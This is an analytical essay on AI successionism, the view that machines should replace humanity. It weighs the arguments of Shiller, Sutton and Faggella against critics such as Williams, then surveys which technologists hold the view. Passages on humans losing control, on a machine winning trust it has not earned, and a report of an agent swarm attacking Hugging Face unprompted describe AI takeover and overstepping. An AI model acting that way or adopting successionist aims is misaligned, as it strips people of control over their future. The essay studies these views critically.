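Shiller suggests that humanity could die out gradually, without force or suicide, as each generation had fewer children than the last. The final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacing ourselves the "good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't say that people would do wrong by refusing. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much.

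He raises and answers three objections. The first is that hardship gives life depth. He replies that designers could include exactly as much hardship as is good for the creatures, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the right amount of cancer. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that it is easier to design a mind from scratch than to repair one, and that human bodies will always need a lot of food and land. The third is that humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as pandas are. He thinks a few small communities of them would be enough. This last answer is a partial concession, since humans would not die out.

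### Better lives or more lives

Shiller's thesis applies only if the artificial creatures have significantly better lives. Other versions of the argument depend on how many artificial creatures there could be. *Eigenism* (2026), which opposes replacement, describes the temptation to reason that the resources keeping one fragile human alive might instead support many contented digital minds, so anyone who adds up welfare should favour the swap. It connects this reasoning with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

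Suppose that the same resources could support any of these worlds:

| World | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion |
| Excellent machine lives | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion |
| Crowded machine lives | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion |

Someone who counts total welfare must prefer the crowded world of mildly satisfied machines, while someone who counts average welfare prefers the machines with excellent lives and ranks the crowded world last, below ours. So a successionist who talks about efficiency has to say which kind they mean. Shiller's version avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is harder to engineer, because copying a mildly satisfied program would not be enough.

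*Eigenism* proposes to block replacement by measuring moral weight with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It credits each member of a group with the average difference they make, across every order in which the members could have joined. A billionth copy of the same program adds almost nothing to a group that already has the others, so it would count for very little. The method handles identical copies well but works less well against Shiller, who expects artificial creatures to be more varied than humans. It also seems to imply that a person with common talents matters less than one with rare talents, which many people would find as repugnant as Parfit's conclusion.

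### The successor that feels nothing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody in it to benefit, and called it a Disneyland without children. If machines can be highly intelligent without having experiences, they might replace humans and fill the galaxy with industry, but leave it no more valuable than an empty galaxy.

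The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition raises this problem. Capability and an ability to survive do not seem to produce moral value by themselves. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, and nobody thinks they should therefore inherit the Earth. Faggella has also asked that a worthy successor be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. But he sums up what matters as "potentia", the philosopher Spinoza's term for a being's power to act and to persist, and an unconscious machine could have plenty of that. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer, tries to be fair to the view, but the best explanation he can give of the term is that, as far as he can tell, it means "the spark of life".

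A successionist can answer that the argument applies only to conscious machines. The cosmologist Martin Rees takes roughly this position in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview with Faggella for The Trajectory. Shiller argues that conscious machines are possible. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, engineers should be able to build something that behaves as we do for the same reasons. We accept that other animals have experiences because they behave like us and have similar processes inside them, so it would be hard to deny that the machine has experiences too. Shiller admits that this doesn't settle the matter and says it is very reasonable to think we might never know.

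For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. Subjective experience here means having one's own viewpoint on the world, for instance seeing things or feeling pain. The table gives the median probabilities.

| AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
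| Exists already (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Individual answers varied widely. The researchers' mean for 2024 was 12%, so a minority must have given figures far above 1%. The answers also predate most of the AI systems that people now use, and neither group has special access to the truth about consciousness. Still, the survey shows that most AI researchers don't treat the second premise as fantasy.

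Two other results are a problem for successionists. Both groups gave a median estimate of only 60% for the chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had experiences. Most of the public thought that an AI would need experiences to match a human as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. If the researchers are right, machines could take over everything that humans do without having any experiences.

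How sure people should be that machines are conscious before making way for them depends on how much better a conscious machine future would be. If a human future is worth 1, and a machine future is worth V if the machines are conscious and 0 if they aren't, the machine future has an expected value of p × V, where p is the probability that they are conscious. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value whenever p is greater than 1/V. With V = 3, people should accept replacement at any probability above one in three, even if there is a 60% risk of leaving the universe empty of consciousness. With V = 1,000,000, they should accept it even if the probability that the machines are conscious is only two in a million. Few people who think conscious machines would be better than us would accept replacement at those odds.

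A successionist doesn't have to take it either, because a third option is to wait, study consciousness and hand over later if the evidence improves. Delay loses little if the future is long, which also weakens e/acc's case for haste, so the larger V is, the stronger the case for patience. The calculation favours immediate replacement only if waiting would somehow lose the chance for good.

### Better for whom?

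Some philosophers hold that one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If people never build the happy machines, no machine is harmed, because none exists to be harmed, whereas living people who want descendants lose something if humanity ends. On this view, people have good reason to make existing beings happy but no reason to create new happy beings, so the third premise is false.

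Successionists answer with the coal example. The people who will live in a ruined climate can't say that it is worse for them either, so anyone who rejects the third premise on these grounds seems to lose the usual objection to ruining the climate. Shiller thinks few people will give up that objection, and so far few have.

Shiller's answer is good, but it proves less than he needs. In the coal example, somebody will exist whichever policy the country chooses, and the question is only which lives are better. Someone can believe that if we are going to create a person, we should create whoever will have the better life, and still see no reason to create anybody. They would agree that couples should choose the healthier of two embryos without thinking that couples who want no children should have some. Applied to machines, this means that if people build conscious AI, they should build it to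 be happy, not that they should build it at all. Shiller can reply that some generation will use the Earth's resources anyway, so we are already choosing between populations, as the country was. But then the argument is about replacing future humans who would have had decent lives, and their potential parents have a large stake in that decision.

Another form of the objection is that things have value only because somebody values them. If so, human music would lose its worth if every listener disappeared. But machines with minds would value things too, so this form of the objection applies only to successors with no inner life.

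### Williams and the charge of speciesism

Successionists call it "speciesism" to prefer humans simply because they are human. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the term in 1970, by analogy with racism, and Peter Singer made it famous in his defence of animals. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly used it against Elon Musk in an argument about AI. Shiller makes the same charge more gently when he compares our attachment to our own species with well-known biases in favour of our own race or sex.

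The English philosopher Bernard Williams accepted the preference for human beings and denied that it was a mere bias. His essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, begins by rejecting the idea that anything matters from the standpoint of the universe. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains that Williams thought this idea had survived among people who believed they had given it up. Anyone who says that rationality or sentience should count, but being human shouldn't, has to explain why. If these properties count because they matter to us, then being human counts too, because it also matters to us. Someone who answers instead that it is "simply better" for the world to contain them has to explain what that means without assuming that things matter from the universe's standpoint.

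Many philosophers try to explain it by imagining an impartial observer who takes in everybody's experiences at once. Williams replied that an observer who took in all the suffering on Earth would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. He concluded that people extend their sympathy outwards from human life, to animals among others, and don't need an impartial point of view to do so.

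Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive on Earth and decide that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. Someone who recognises only abstract merits such as intelligence would have to consider helping them. Williams thought the only question left to ask was "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). He compared loyalty to one's species with loyalty to a culture under threat of assimilation. He knew how much violence such loyalties have caused, but thought people are entitled to them.

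Williams's argument answers successionism better than it answers the critics he had in mind, because his aliens closely resemble what the successionists propose. Sutton invites his listeners to "take the point of view of the universe", a point of view that Williams thought did not exist.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu gives two answers. The first is that his position doesn't depend on the universe caring what happens. Suffering is bad, which gives everybody a reason to prevent it, whatever their loyalties. The second is that a racist could use Williams's words to defend himself, by saying that his race matters to him and that he needs no further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists who try to justify themselves resort to false claims, for instance about intelligence, while concern for human beings doesn't depend on any such claim.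 This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Savulescu. A candid racist who made no false claims would still be wrong, so something other than the depth of a loyalty must decide whether it is acceptable.

I think whether loyalty to humans is justified depends on what it leads people to do to others. Parents may spend their money on their own children without wronging the children they never had, but they may not enslave the neighbours' children. People who decline to build machine successors likewise wrong nobody, since no such machines exist. If conscious machines did exist, loyalty to humans would not excuse mistreating them. Sutton emphasised this in a 2023 talk in Toronto where, according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some of them should be more like citizens, though he made an exception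 for systems such as self-driving cars. But that is a case for sharing the world with such machines once they exist, or for not creating them, and neither requires humans to die out.

### From a better world to a duty

Even if a machine world would be better, it doesn't follow that anybody may impose it. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for their organs, but almost everybody thinks the surgeon must not do it. Shiller agrees that a machine world shouldn't be imposed by force, and Sutton said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was very important that any change be voluntary.

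If succession is truly voluntary, humans will probably not die out. Suppose that 99% of eight billion people choose to stop having children and the other 1% carry on. That leaves 80 million people, and if their numbers double every fifty years, they will pass today's population in about 330 years. A voluntary programme therefore ends with humans and machines living side by side unless every community agrees to stop having children, which would be unprecedented. Otherwise, human extinction would require someone to overrule the people who refused.

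Humans might also disappear without violence but still without their consent. *Eigenism* notes that replacement could happen because people stand by while economic forces wear away human influence. For example, children might become unaffordable if machines owned most of the land. A successionist who cares about consent should object to this as much as to an army of robots. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related point about successionists like Faggella, who oppose tormenting or destroying people but remain open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. Their opposition to harm doesn't settle who should set humanity's goals in the meantime.

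The argument also depends on the Earth being scarce. Shiller says that our planet's resources would do more good if machines had them, and on a crowded planet that might be true. But the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and machines, unlike us, would be well suited to living elsewhere. If they took the rest, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans, and the total amount of value would hardly change. So even if there is a strong case for creating machine minds, the case for removing people to make room for them is very weak. It is even weaker if we expect the machines to spread through the galaxy.

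Shiller assumes that people can build machines that are caring, loyal, wise and good-humoured. His argument therefore depends on alignment, or something very like it, working almost perfectly. Other successionists reject alignment. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a subculture that expects AIs to become our moral superiors and thinks it wrong even to align them with human values. Sutton, in Toronto, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. These views are hard to combine with Shiller's, because if nobody shapes the machines' character, nobody can promise that it will be good or that the machines will live the splendid lives he describes.

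A successionist might reply that minds far wiser than ours will find better values by themselves. Hume's view implies that they might also find more effective ways to pursue whatever they happened to want. Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus among researchers or the public on whether AI systems with experiences would treat people more morally.

Faggella replies that he wants only a worthy successor. In Nonzero's *AI After Us* (2026), he and the writer Robert Wright discuss succession scenarios to avoid. According to a *WIRED* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, his test is whether the intelligence is so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life. The standard is demanding, but relying on our preference to apply it is risky. A machine clever enough to deserve our trust would also be clever enough to win it without deserving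 it, and we would gladly prefer the machine in either case.

Faggella's guests also disagree about what worthiness is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's episode is titled *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's is titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. Someone could accept either idea and still expect humans to be around to benefit.

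### Machines as children

Parents accept that their children will replace them, and may hope the children will be better people. If machines are our children too, it would be mean-spirited to hold them back. Moravec built his book on this comparison. Sutton says people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified.

The comparison is most convincing when it concerns what a future without humans would mean to people alive now. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that humanity would end soon after our own deaths. A cancer researcher or a historian, for example, works partly for people who aren't born yet. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts this and argues that our successors needn't be biological, because human-like machines could remember us,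 continue our projects and so help to keep our lives meaningful. That is a consolation if humanity is going to end anyway. The argument gives people a reason to have artificial children, perhaps as well as ordinary ones, but not to have only artificial ones.

Seeing machines as our children also depends on their inheriting something from us, which for Moravec was human culture. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, Sutton predicts that AI will stop relying on human data and learn instead from its own experience, which he thinks will make it much more powerful. If he is right, machines will take less from us as they become more capable, making it harder to see them as our heirs.

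Dwarkesh Patel challenged Sutton's appeal to kinship when he interviewed him in 2025. Patel said that the Nazis were human too, yet we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested that people treat AI as good parents treat a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm without planning its career. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, then accepted that parents do try to pass on general principles. The comparison with children therefore supports a long and careful upbringing for AI. It also suggests that people may withhold control from AI if that upbringing fails, just as a mother need not hand her house to a violent son.

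### Inevitability gives no reason to approve

Sutton's best-known argument is not really about value. He gave it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

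He concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps. The first is true today, but countries that disagree about almost everything have managed to ban particular technologies. The fourth is the weakest, because physicists don't rule over generals, and an intelligent being that wants nothing for itself, or that people have built to take orders, may never gain any power. More intelligent species probably do win out over very long periods, and that is the comparison Sutton has in mind. But in Toronto he and his fellow speakers agreed that technological progress can look inevitable and still meet unforeseen downturns, and that individual decisions can matter, which would make "inevitable" too strong a word for his conclusion.

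The abstract of his 2026 talk goes on to say that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. But even if all four steps are right, being inevitable doesn't make something worth embracing. The Sun will scorch the Earth in several billion years, and nobody thinks that it ought to. If an event is certain, people can't have a duty to prevent it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. For the same reason, they can't have a duty to bring it about. They can only decide how to meet it, and they can prepare for it without celebrating it.

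Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes somebody who separates the prediction that machines will take over from the claim that they should. He builds AI at one of the large companies. He told her that nobody can now stop superintelligence, and that once it arrives, humans will permanently lose power to a machine that he hopes will be kind. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thinks it better than everybody dying.

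Sutton's reasons for enthusiasm come from a different argument. He told Patel that the universe has passed from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now entering an age of design. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while people will understand the minds they design and so can improve them. This explains why the change would be important, but many important changes have been bad, as Patel observed when he mentioned the Bolshevik Revolution. *Experience beats knowledge*, from NUS News, reports that Sutton told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", although he conceded to Patel that some forms of succession would be bad.

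He also argues that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, so they have little control to lose. He thinks we should give up the sense of entitlement that comes from having been here first. His argument has some merit, but people with little influence still lose a great deal when someone takes away what they have, as in a coup.

### Three ways to leave

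The arguments are easier to judge against particular ways the human era might end. In each of the three imagined here, a machine civilisation flourishes for a million years afterwards.

In the first ending, which Shiller proposes, people gradually and voluntarily stop having children. They live comfortably, and the last of them die in old age among machines that are fond of them. Many people find this sad but not wicked. If you would find it sadder for the last humans to leave an empty planet, with no machines, then you already think that machine lives can be worth something. But you may not think they are worth more than human lives. One test is to compare the first ending with a future in which people go on having children and share the solar system with the machines. I suspect most people who could tolerate the first ending would still prefer this shared future, and an argument for succession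 has to show that they are wrong.

In another, the machines kill everybody one night, painlessly, and then build the same civilisation. Someone who cares only about total value has trouble objecting. The killings destroy eight billion lives, but a million years of flourishing might contain a quadrillion, so the murders change the total by less than one part in a hundred thousand. If a massacre were the only way to get the machines, a strict maximiser would have to choose it over a slightly worse human future. Shiller can refuse because he rules out force. But he then accepts that it is sometimes wrong to bring about a better world, and his opponents can ask what else should hold us back besides the wishes of people already alive.

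In the last ending, everybody uploads their mind to a computer. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in the technology industry want this, including some who reject successionism. They are happy for posthumans to replace our biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Moravec thought uploading was possible. In *Mind Children* he describes a robot surgeon that copies a brain one thin layer at a time, while the patient stays awake and checks that each simulated layer feels the same as the original. He held that the patient survives because a person is a pattern, not the matter it is in.

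If Moravec was right about uploading, Williams's loyal humans could accept it for themselves. But if the usual doubts about identity or consciousness are justified, humanity would end because people consented to uploading in the mistaken belief that they would survive it. No one would find out, because the uploads would behave just as the patients had and keep reporting that they felt fine.

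## Who in the technology industry holds these views

Many technologists whom journalists describe as wanting machines to supersede humans have said something milder. A person can want this outcome, find it tolerable, merely expect it, or oppose it. The evidence about prominent people also varies widely in quality, from signed essays to other people's memories of an argument at a party.

### Page and Musk

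Larry Page, who co-founded Google, may be the most powerful person reported to want machine successors, though the evidence consists entirely of what other people say about him. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes an argument between Page and Elon Musk, who now runs SpaceX and its AI division, at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, in the words quoted by the Futurism writer Frank Landymore.

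Musk gave a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped found. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he told the court that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

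In both accounts Page welcomes digital minds, but he accepts human extinction only in Musk's. Musk had a motive to tell the story that way, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit, and Fortune (2026) noted that he traced the whole story of the company to Page's insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it an "oft-told story". *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that he had never told it under oath before and that Page hasn't commented. An oath makes lying riskier, but an account of a private conversation eleven years ago is hard to disprove.

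Tegmark's research institute had taken a large donation from Musk, but Tegmark published his account well before the lawsuit. So in 2015 Page probably did hope for machine successors to humans. It is less certain that he would have accepted human extinction, and his present view is unknown.

Musk's position has changed. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. On 5 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* reported that he now described this role as a possible success, though he still warned of AI's risks. Teslo quotes him as saying that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success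 condition for a biological bootloader".

That sentence is ambiguous. A boot loader succeeds when the main program starts, so Musk may have meant only that if this is humanity's role, reaching the stars would be a good way to fulfil it. Teslo thinks he has accepted the idea, and his interviews mostly support her view. In a July interview with *The Economist*, summarised in *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten. He also looked forward to an age of abundance.

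In October he said much the same to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on a podcast. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling them. He wants developers to train AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe, so that it will find human civilisation worth preserving. People would survive because machines found them interesting, an idea close to Bernal's human zoo. Musk expects humans to lose control and now seems to accept it. A pseudonymous summary and an edited translation are poor evidence of his exact words, but they agree with each other and with the October post.

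### Altman, Thiel and the e/acc label

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used the same image in a December 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He guessed that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He preferred merging, which would transform humans rather than replace them, because he expected two species that both wanted to dominate the planet to come into conflict. The post is good evidence of what he thought then, before OpenAI had a product that the public used, but weaker evidence of what he thinks now.

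Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is often cited for hesitating when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him the question in June 2025 and remarked on how long he hesitated. Thiel replied that the question raised many others. When Douthat asked directly whether humanity should survive, Thiel said yes, then talked about transhumanism and its ideal of turning the natural body into an immortal one.

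Thiel clearly hesitates in the recording, but a pause is weak evidence of what somebody believes. Anyone who hopes for transformation could reasonably find Douthat's question difficult, because if everyone alive became immortal and had children unlike any present human, the human race would have endured in one sense and ended in another. Thiel's answer places him among those who want humans to change a great deal, and it is no evidence that he wants machines to replace them.

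Executives who adopted the e/acc label are harder to classify. Writing in Vox, Sigal Samuel treats several of them as supporters of successionism. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social-media profile and invested in Guillaume Verdon's company, which aims to build extremely efficient computers. Altman once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

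None of this shows what either man wants for humanity. Altman's post reads like banter between competitors, and an investor can want cheaper computing for many reasons. The label is also weak evidence of a person's views, since people with views as different as Verdon's and Marc Andreessen's have used it.

The table sorts the people whose statements are clearest. For some of them, only a view about one form of supersession is on record.

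| Person | Attitude | Date and wording | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Wants it | 2015: "natural and desirable next step" | Second-hand, from two people who disagreed with him |
| Richard Sutton | Wants it, with exceptions | Since 2023: AI's succession should be welcomed | His own talks and interviews |
| Daniel Faggella | Wants it if the successor is worthy | 2025: a mind we would "gladly prefer" to decide the future | His own invitation and talks |
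| Guillaume Verdon | Accepts replacement | 2022: "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" | A newsletter that he co-wrote |
| Elon Musk | Feared it, now expects and seems to accept it | 2014: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader"; 2026: "a great success condition" | His own posts, plus indirect reports of interviews |
| Sam Altman | Wants transformation, to avoid replacement | 2017: merge or be a "biological bootloader" | His own essay, now old |
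| Peter Thiel | Wants humanity to survive, and to be transformed | June 2025: "yes", after a long pause | A recorded interview |
| Garry Tan | Unclear | "e/acc" in his profile | A label only |
| Marc Andreessen | Opposes machine rule | 2023: "All the machines work for us" | His own manifesto |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Opposes it | 2025: humanity "at the top of the food chain" | His own essay |

### Two invited rooms

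The people in the table are famous, so they are a poor sample of the industry. Faggella's Worthy Successor symposia have drawn some less famous people. In 2025, about 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists met in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge to hear talks about what should come after humanity. Faggella had told a *WIRED* reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition", not AI that serves forever as humanity's tool.

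One speaker was the essayist Ginevra Davis, who later published *The Silicon Man* in Arena Magazine. Davis thinks creating our successors may be humanity's purpose. In a line Teslo quotes, she writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

Faggella held another symposium in September 2025, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She reports that the audience included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff from think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. He asked whether humans were the best carrier, and the audience applauded loudly.

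Afterwards a couple of dozen of them went for drinks on a hotel balcony, and they turned out to want different things. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and then "take it off the leash", letting it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learnt from human writing, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that.

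Samuel concludes that successionism "is not a fringe view". Her reporting is good evidence that people who hold it work at important companies, but a gathering of invited guests can't show how many of them there are. Suppose 20,000 people around San Francisco work on AI. Faggella could have filled the mansion with 100 supporters whether one in 200 of those workers liked his idea, which would be 100 people, or one in four did, which would be 5,000.

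Attending an event also doesn't mean agreeing with its organisers' views. At the New York event, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella congratulated him on his courage and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, the opposing view is rare, and as its leading organiser he has no obvious reason to understate its support.

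### What surveys of researchers asked

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. About 68% thought that good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

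AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey's organisers showed most questions to only 5% to 50% of participants, so that they could ask about more topics. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, although critics have suggested that respondents skipped many of the questions. The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied, to check how representative their sample was. So the survey is reasonable evidence of what AI researchers expected in 2023, though AI has improved so much since then that the dates they predicted are probably outdated.

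AI Impacts asked researchers what they expected, not what they wanted. It gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a successionist who expected happy machines to outlive us had no good way to say so. The optimists' answers are just as hard to interpret. One might have imagined people living well with obedient machines, while another might have imagined a wise AI running everything.

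In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, let the organisers publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. These people work on preventing catastrophe, so they probably worry more than the average researcher. The question also combined replacement with handover, though people might judge the two very differently.

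No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would want machines to succeed humans. It would be easy to ask them to rank three futures: one in which humans stay in charge, one in which a kind AI governs humans, and one in which humans gradually and voluntarily die out and leave thriving machines behind. If the survey were anonymous, people could admit to an unpopular answer.

### What insiders report

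Without such a survey, the best evidence of how common these views are comes from people who spend time among AI researchers. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told *The Wall Street Journal* that some researchers regard a preference for people over AI as a "mind virus". Landymore quotes Lanier's estimate that the number who think so "is small", but that they hold very influential positions. Landymore also points out that Sutton, the view's most distinguished advocate, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

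The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man at a conference who was less worried about what would happen to humans than that "the monkeys", meaning humans, "are still running the show". Another influential person told her on a walk that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to people next year. Sun doesn't think this belief is common within the companies, but it worries her because it is hard to agree on safety rules with people who don't agree that humans should stay in control.

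Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay in November 2026. She had already overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Like Sun, she doesn't think this view is common, and she says most people she has met want humanity to survive. She much more often met people who were resigned to a handover. Many of the people she met see giving a benevolent AI control over humanity as one of the better outcomes available.

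Lanier, Sun and Teslo all dislike successionism, and critics have some incentive to make a dangerous idea sound widespread. This makes it more credible when all three say that few people hold it. They could still all be wrong in the same direction, since their social circles overlap and none of them has counted how many people hold the view.

People also accept a handover for very different reasons. The AI company employee whom Teslo quotes is resigned to one only because he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence. He would presumably choose human control if he came to believe people could keep it.

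The blogger Scott Alexander, who has many readers in the industry, goes further in a passage that Teslo quotes. He imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, so they could tell it what to do. He would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". His preference for a handover depends on a condition that may be impossible to meet. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that such a machine was benevolent.

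### The leaders who called for a slowdown

The heads of the largest AI companies have recently sounded less resigned. In July 2026, employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that asked Washington to help plan a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they wanted an international framework that could hold back AI development, because no company could risk slowing down alone.

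*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that four leaders backed the idea of pacing frontier AI development on Saturday 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

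In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He stressed that pacing development doesn't mean halting it. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

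Some observers doubted their motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies from competition. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thought this was a reason not to let the industry police itself.

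The leaders did accept some constraints. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI also promised to support international rules for "preserving human control", even if that meant slower progress. Altman said pacing was worthwhile despite its significant drawbacks. These commitments are better evidence than a tweet because outsiders can check whether the companies keep them.

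Even a sincere call for a slowdown shows only that someone thinks AI is moving too fast. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay about three weeks before he described spreading superintelligence as a success for a biological boot loader. These statements are compatible, because someone who hopes for machine successors has reason to want them built carefully. For the same reason, the petition's 1,200 signatures don't measure how many AI workers reject successionism, although it attracted about twelve times as many people as the San Francisco symposium. Opposing a slowdown doesn't make someone a successionist either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted the idea of a coordinated slowdown, but that alone doesn't suggest that he wants machines to govern.

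Amodei and the employee whom Teslo met differ most clearly on inevitability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train AI systems, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether developers hold back a system when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He might be too hopeful about how much such choices can achieve, but he can't consistently excuse himself by saying that nothing anyone does will matter.

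### Does successionism relieve a guilty conscience?

In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed an explanation for why successionism spreads among the people who build AI. Many of them know the arguments that AI could kill everyone, but they build it anyway. Most people want to think of themselves as good, so this causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Kulveit suggests that people adopt and repeat beliefs that relieve it, whether or not those beliefs are true. Researchers who believe that machines are our rightful heirs can see helping to end the human era as heroic.

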